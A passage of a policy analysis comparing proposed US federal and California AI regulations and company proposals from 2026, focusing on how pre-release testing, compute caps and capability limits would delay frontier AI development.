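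| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Third parties test for four risks; the government can block or reverse a release | Mainly release |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI tests models but cannot block them | Release, until a deadline passes |

### Delay as a cost, or as the purpose

Supporters of AI rules disagree about whether slower development is a drawback or the goal. Some want reviewers to catch dangerous models and otherwise take as little time as possible. The Trump administration and many supporters of private auditing take this view. The administration's June order disclaimed any new power to license models. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, wants a competitive market of independent verifiers, and Capitol Releases quotes him as saying the FRONTIER Act shows that "we can move fast and still get this right".

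Others want AI to advance more slowly so that safeguards can catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the California bill because it could "meaningfully slow down AI development" and leave more time for safety research. They advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, so they are not neutral. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses the bill and says of the slowdown, "That's the point." He thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could be less than a year away. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

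In June, Dario Amodei asked for mandatory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* but warned that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits and discourage innovation. By September, after the summer's incidents, he wanted the leading developers to improve their models more slowly.

Some safety groups have asked for strict rules without asking for a slower pace. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups called for binding government standards and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

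Whether a rule is a good one depends on whether it is meant to slow development. A 30-day review that fits within a developer's planned testing causes no delay, which is ideal for people who see delay as a drawback and nearly useless for people who want a slowdown.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

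The MONITOR Act, a licensing bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, any delay it causes should be compared with the informal holds of June, which lasted 13 and 19 days. LawAI argues that Congress should replace this kind of improvised blocking, which lacks due process, with legislation.

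Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California already uses the same threshold. An earlier draft of the bill would have required developers to accept audits by licensed private organisations and fined them $1 million per violation. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

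The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment, so a developer's own researchers might have to wait for a new model. The research time lost depends on how much better each model is at research than the last. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, each model makes research 20% faster than its predecessor did, and testing takes 30 days. During testing, the researchers do in 30 days what they could have done in 25 with the new model, so the developer loses five days per model. It would lose 15 days if each model doubled the speed of research, and all 30 if the review stopped all work.

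The draft would also let CAISI require developers to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These limits could slow development far more than any test. If the frontier now advances at 28 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, twice the trend to June 2026, a limit of 14 points a year would double the time each gain takes.

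The bill's sponsors do not describe it as a slowdown. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, emphasises safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties and emergency powers against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says developers should show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Whether the Act slowed development would therefore depend largely on how CAISI used its power to set limits.

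The SAFE AI Act would also take effect late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of all three will have to reintroduce them. Even if the new Congress passed the Act on its first day, most of it would not apply until July 2028. A developer on a four-month cycle would finish four more models during those 18 months.

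In September, senators debated a vaguer approach, a duty of care, which would have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A duty of care has no built-in waiting period, but "reasonable steps" could mean many things, and companies have held products back from Europe over wording no vaguer than that.

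### California would limit research directly

California lawmakers introduced several AI bills on December 7, the first day of their new session. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53, the state's existing law on frontier models. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is much more aggressive. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, including computing and staff pay.

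From April 1, 2027, SB 27 would cap the share of its computing power that such a company may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The effect depends on the percentage. If a company now uses 60% of its chips for research and the cap is 40%, its research computing falls by a third. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, which weights computing at 45%, the company then advances 17% more slowly and loses about 61 days of progress a year. If AI agents running on the same chips do three quarters of its research, the slowdown is 30%, or about 108 days.

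Because the cap is a percentage, research could still grow with the company. If the company's total computing power rose 10% a month, as it has at the largest data centres, it would regain its old amount of research computing in about four months, though it would still have a third less than it would without the cap. It could also sell customers the use of the freed chips, which would reduce its financial loss but leave it with a large stock of chips to move back into research if the state ever lifted the cap. Progress could then jump just as the extra time for safeguards ended.

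SB 27's other main limit is that, for a set period after last changing a model's weights, a developer may not use the model to automate frontier research. It may still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. Customers could therefore have a model before the researchers building its successor could use it for that work. This is the reverse of the June 2026 holds, when researchers could mostly keep using models that customers could not. A short wait would have only a modest effect, judging by Lifland's estimate of about two weeks' delay from the 14-day version that Anthropic is already trying.

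Mowshowitz notes that the bill also sets minimum spending on safety and security and could lead to speed limits or even absolute limits on capability, which the government would adjust over time. He describes another bill, SB 11, as an outright moratorium. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package's moratorium is temporary and covers self-improving AI.

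None of these proposals is law. Ordinary California statutes take effect the following January at the earliest, so an April start would normally need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would override state laws on model development for three years.

### What the companies propose

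Amodei's June essay bases its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test every AI model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release, with safeguards against political favouritism.

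The essay sets no time limit for the tests, and aviation is a poor guide to how long they should take. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while a frontier developer replaces its best model within a few months. Amodei borrows from aviation the principle that a dangerous product must pass a test, but the schedule would have to be much shorter.

The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to members of Congress gave the government less room to act. Politico obtained a copy, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*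 that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. After a backlash over safety, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer must wait when the evidence is unclear. Under a licence, the developer waits until an official is satisfied. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer can launch unless an official shows imminent, large-scale harm, so doubt causes no delay. Officials would probably have struggled to justify the suspension of Claude Fable 5 under that test, since they never published evidence of harm on that scale. But a new model's dangers are often uncertain at launch, and a government that must prove imminent disaster may have to allow the launch before it has the evidence.

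OpenAI's June blueprint guards even more firmly against launch delays. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses it provision by provision. CAISI would test models before release but could not block them, and a developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. It would delay developers little if it only wrote tests in advance, and more if every model needed its certificate.

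By late November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Such a limit would delay only developers whose safeguards were not yet good enough, for as long as they took to improve them.

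The plan needs a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. His objections are strong, because a developer could keep its perplexity above an agreed floor and continue to build more dangerous models.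 The limit would then take up some research time and provide little safety.

China's state-run Global Times has dismissed American calls to "pace the frontier" as an attempt to protect market dominance. A limit that applied only to American companies would let Chinese developers close the gap while the leaders waited. A shared limit at the leaders' present level would not constrain Chinese developers at first, because they would need months to reach it. Beijing might still refuse, since accepting the limit could mean giving up the chance to overtake the American companies.

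### What decides the length of the wait

A fixed deadline protects a developer only if the law also specifies what happens when the authority misses it. Suppose reviews are due in 30 days, but one in five needs another 60. If developers may launch on day 30 anyway, nobody waits longer, but a fifth of the models reach the public before testers have finished. Those models are likely to be the hardest to judge, and perhaps the most dangerous. If developers must wait for the review to finish, the average wait rises to 42 days. Officials under pressure may also approve a model just before the deadline, as drug reviewers may have done. A compromise would allow a release to selected partners on day 30, or one extension that officials must justify in writing.

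Developers lose less time if the review runs alongside their own testing. Evaluators who already work inside a company can start early, and several proposals would put them there. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares them to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories and watch production in real time. But these evaluators would be testing an unfinished model, and late training can add abilities or weaken safeguards, so someone would still have to check the final version. Evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may also find it harder to delay one of its launches.

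An authority could save more time by approving the developer instead of each model. It would inspect the company's security, testing methods and management once, then check only some of its releases. The danger is visible in aviation, where the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft. A further problem with AI is that a company with a good record can still train a model with an ability that none of its earlier models had. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building complete exploits, for example, was new when Anthropic announced the model.

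Regulators could instead match the length of review to the danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a scale of hazard levels, similar to those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. Government agencies would publish the scale within six months. Ordinary models could then launch quickly while the riskiest ones waited. But officials have to test a model to know its level, and a quick first test could misclassify a dangerous model.

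All these arrangements need enough testers. Suppose six developers each release three models a year, the models arrive at random times, and one team needs 30 days to review each. Two teams could just about handle the work, but a model would wait about 18 days on average before its review began. A third team would cut that to two or three days. If the law lets developers launch when the authority is late, a shortage of testers instead means more models are released without a full review. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint, whose force would depend on CAISI's staffing.

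The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would use private verifiers, which could add testers faster than a government office could. The safety objection is that verifiers may compete to please the companies they examine. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that delayed a launch would still get its fee, but the developer could hire a different one for the next model.
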